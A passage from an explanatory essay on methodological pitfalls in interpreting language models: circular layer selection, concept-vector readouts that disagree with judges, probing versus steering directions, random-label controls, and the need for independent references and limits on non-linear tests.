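Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42 per cent of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may be small and a claim may not depend on the affected result.

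Studies of language models involve similar choices, such as which layer to probe. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports each probe's best score across all layers and acknowledges that these scores are optimistic, because the layer was chosen using the same test set. In a check on steering, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the steering strength on one half of the examples and measuring the effect on the other half, repeated over twenty random splits.

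### Data, vectors and assumptions

Splitting the data prevents a vector from scoring well by fitting noise, but researchers can still use the same vector to label the new data. Suppose the vector for "yellow" responds to any mention of colour. A new text about a red shovel will then score high on both "yellow" and "shovel". If the researchers use those scores to decide what the text is about, they will label it as a text about a yellow shovel and not discover the mistake.

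A test can also reuse a method's assumptions, even with new data and a new vector. The "abelian group" vector described earlier wrongly scored texts about S₃ above texts about the integers. Averaging over fresh texts about abelian groups would probably give a vector with the same fault, and the two vectors would agree closely despite it.

### Steering that only the readout detected

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff used the same vector to steer a model's answers and to measure the effect. Gangloff added the vector for a mathematical concept while the model answered unrelated prompts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?" The model then reread its finished answer without steering, and Gangloff measured how far the average activation had moved along the concept vector. A second language model compared each steered answer with an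 unsteered one, without labels showing which was which, and judged which was more about the concept.

Gangloff calibrated both measures by inserting sentences that were about the concept but never named it into unsteered answers. The judge's score in the table is the probability that it chose the changed text as more about the concept, minus the probability that it chose the original.

| Change | Readout, in standard deviations | Judge's score |
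|---|---|---|
| One inserted sentence | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Two inserted sentences | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| Four inserted sentences | +0.57 | +0.63 |
| Steering | +0.21 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

The readout scored the concept higher in steered text than in text with a real sentence about the concept inserted, but the judge's scores showed no difference between the two. Disruption from the insertion does not by itself explain the judge's scores in the inserted cases, because a sentence about an unrelated concept scored only +0.01.

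The model read the answers without the added vector, so arithmetic alone did not guarantee the rise in the readout. Steering must have changed the wording in some way that raises the readout. It may have spread a little of the concept over the whole answer, where the judge might miss it more easily than in a single sentence. Inserting real content just as thinly would test this. However, the steered answers almost never contained the concept's name, which suggests that the readout rose for some other reason.

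Steering had more effect on texts that were already about a related concept. In the smaller of the two models, adding the vector for a more general concept raised the frequency of that concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words. The judge didn't detect this increase either, but its result is less informative here because, on these texts, it had responded only to inserted sentences that named the concept.

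Very strong steering made the readout misleading. When Gangloff subtracted a concept vector scaled to 1.3 times the typical length of an activation, the readout should have fallen, but it rose by 28 to 209 standard deviations. The answers that Gangloff inspected were incoherent.

These experiments used single concepts, but a related test suggests that steering with the sum of two perpendicular concept vectors would probably raise both readouts substantially, whether or not the text became more about either concept. Directions 30 degrees from a concept vector kept about 90 per cent of its effect on the readout, and the effect fell to half only at 45 to 60 degrees. The sum of two perpendicular vectors lies 45 degrees from each, at the near end of that range. (For this test, Gangloff built the vectors by subtracting the average over general mathematical texts.)

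### Reading and writing directions

Gangloff calls the concept vector a *reading vector* because its readout is meant to reveal the concept in a text. The corresponding *writing vector* is the direction that, when added at a given layer, most increases the model's score for the concept's name as the next word. If the model splits the name into several pieces, the writing vector is the direction for the first piece. Anyone who steers with a reading vector assumes that the two directions are similar.

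The table compares them in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each rank is the name's position when Gangloff adds the concept vector and orders all possible next words by how much their probability rises. Adding the writing vector typically puts the name first.

| | Emotions | Mathematical concepts with everyday names | Other mathematical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, 7B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
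| Average cosine, 32B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rank of the name, 7B | 46–60 | 160–200 | 1,500–3,800 |
| Rank of the name, 32B | 20–40 | 1,900–3,700 | 16,000–29,000 |

A cosine of 0.01 means that a concept vector needs about 100 times the strength of the writing vector to promote the name equally. The text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths. Emotion vectors need about 11 to 18 times the strength of the writing vector. They also point mostly in other directions, but they overlap with the writing direction enough to have a noticeable effect.

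Gangloff suggests that this difference comes from the words that usually follow each kind of text. An angry letter is likely to continue in an angry tone, so anger affects many of the possible next words. A mathematical text often continues with "so" or "therefore", whatever concept it is about. This explanation is plausible but untested. It predicts that techniques with characteristic phrases, such as "base case" for induction, should have vectors that steer the model's writing better. If it is right, successful steering with emotions doesn't show that the same procedure works for shovels or monoids.

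A probe that detects a concept well can steer poorly, even when the concept vector itself steers well. Suppose a concept moves activations by (1,1), but for unrelated reasons the second coordinate also varies with three times the standard deviation of the first. The best linear probe then has weights proportional to (1, 1/9), because the second coordinate is noisier. Steering along those weights would change the second coordinate only a ninth as much as the first, although the concept changes both equally.

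In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested directions ranging from such a probe to the plain difference of averages in three models. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes ranked a text with the concept above one without it in 96 to 98 per cent of comparisons. The best steering directions always lay closer to the difference of averages. The best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of that difference's steering effect for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment. A good probe can therefore sometimes steer, but we can't tell when from its accuracy.

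Sparse autoencoders show a similar division. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents by how well they matched the words that activated them and by how strongly they promoted related words in the output. Few latents scored high on both. One latent responded to words like "primary", but strongly increasing it made the model repeat "school". When Arad and colleagues excluded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. A latent chosen from the texts that activate it therefore needs a separate test of its effect on the output.

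### Checks that can fail

A useful test must be able to show that the composed vector is wrong. The held-out combinations described in the first section make this possible, provided that researchers also choose the layer and any other settings without using the yellow-shovel texts. Even if the vector predicts well, that doesn't show whether the model uses the combination.

Training a probe on shuffled labels measures how much it can achieve by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control described in the first section. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy, and a small neural network reached 97.3 per cent. When each word had a random label, the linear probe still reached 71.2 per cent and the neural network 92.8 per cent. The neural network's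 score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech.

The results of a random-label control depend on how the labels are assigned. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" gets the same random label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text. The control may therefore reward memorising that wouldn't solve the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this control made one probing method look the least selective, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

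For composed concepts, the control should keep the parts fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for reasoning steps, shuffling the success and failure labels only among activations from the same position in the reasoning, so that a probe couldn't beat the control just by recognising the position. For yellow shovels, one would shuffle the labels among texts that mention both yellow things and shovels. A probe that merely detected both words would then not beat the control. A probe could still beat it by detecting that "yellow" comes directly before "shovel", so the texts should also vary in wording.

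Baselines that don't use the model address another form of circularity. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that analyses presenting existing knowledge as new discovery may have affected more than three thousand studies in that field. Rubinov recommends testing a proposed discovery against a benchmark built from what researchers already know. Word counts can serve as such a benchmark for language, as they did for mathematical concepts. If they match the probe's score, that score is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary, although it may.

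A second probing method helps only if its errors could differ from those of the first. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built vectors for Kantian ethics, which bases moral judgments on rules, and utilitarianism, which bases them on an act's effects on welfare. They used three methods: an average difference, a principal direction and a trained classifier. All three gave similar directions, but they all started from the same contrast between a neutral instruction and one asking for an ethical framework.

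Scoring the model's answers to dilemmas not used to build the vectors exposed the problem. Written instructions for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, but the Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed both scores in nearly the same way and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical framework. The part that distinguished the two made up only 5 to 8 per cent of a vector's squared length, which implies a cosine of about 0.87 between them. Their sum would have a cosine of 0.97 with each, so it would score as an almost perfect combination of the two frameworks on the circular test.

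The useful control here was a competing concept rather than a random direction. For yellow shovels, one could compare steering towards "yellow" plus "shovel" with steering towards "yellow" plus "bucket" and towards "red" plus "shovel". If only the first made the model write about yellow shovels, that would be good evidence that the parts combine as intended. As with the combined traits earlier, it would not be good evidence that the model has a separate representation of the pair.

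### Where the reference comes from

Shani (2026) argues in *From Found to Designed* that researchers still need criteria to distinguish a concept that a model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the probe. One suggestion is to test whether a representation recurs in models trained from different random starting points. This would rule out some features that appear in a single model by chance, but a misleading pattern in the training text could also recur across models.

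*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) shows why consistency should be checked against an independent reference. Seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters had to communicate a hidden pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, by choosing one description from a fixed list of sizes. The study scored their choices in three ways, giving 21 combinations of model and scoring rule. The choice depended on the objects in all 21, but in eight it could not be distinguished from random selection in how well it identified the right pair. With 125 test items, small differences could have gone unnoticed. A simple baseline that compared word vectors did better than 15 of the 21 combinations.

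The study could detect this because its reference came from human ratings of the objects. Huynh summarises the rule as "The test is provenance, not format": a vector fitted to people's judgements of which objects are alike can serve as a reference, but a vector of the same length fitted to text cannot. The standard for a composed concept, such as what counts as a yellow shovel, must likewise come from outside the model and the method that produced u and v. Human labels meet this rule, as do computer-generated scenes in which a program sets each object's colour.

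Gangloff's judge only partly meets this requirement, because it is a Qwen language model and the two steered models were also built on Qwen models. Agreement between the judge and the readout would have been weaker evidence than agreement between people and the readout. The disagreement between the judge and the readout still shows that the readout can rise without a change that the judge detects.

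A reference with an independent origin can still be wrong, because people may hold the same misleading associations that appear in a model's training texts. The rule prevents researchers from judging a method by a standard that the method produced, but they still have to show that the standard measures the right thing.

### When every method assumes linearity

Most of these methods are designed to find directions. If a model represents "yellow shovel" non-linearly, an average difference and a linear probe might give matching results and both fail to detect it.

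The objection is correct about negative results. If several linear methods find no separate component for yellow shovels, the model may still have one that they can't detect. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in a pretrained language model of a non-linear representation that played an identified causal role. But *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that following curved paths through activation space changed several behaviours more than adding a straight vector did, which suggests that straight directions can be a poor approximation, at least for large changes.

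Agreement between linear methods is still some evidence, because linear methods can disagree. In the experiments above, probes and average differences often gave different directions, and some accurate probes steered badly. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods use different texts, positions and contrasts, because they then share little besides linearity.

Allowing any non-linear method would make this problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests that match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then swap activations between inputs to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible matching can make any network fit any algorithm. In one experiment on a language task, the test gave a perfect score to networks with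 random weights, because the matching had supplied the structure that the test was supposed to find.

A non-linear test for composed concepts would therefore need a limit on its flexibility and would have to fail on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, simpler matchings were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity a test needs can be informative. A non-linear detector for yellow shovels would be convincing if it worked on unseen wordings, beat an equally flexible detector built from the readouts for "yellow" and "shovel", and performed much worse on the same network before training.
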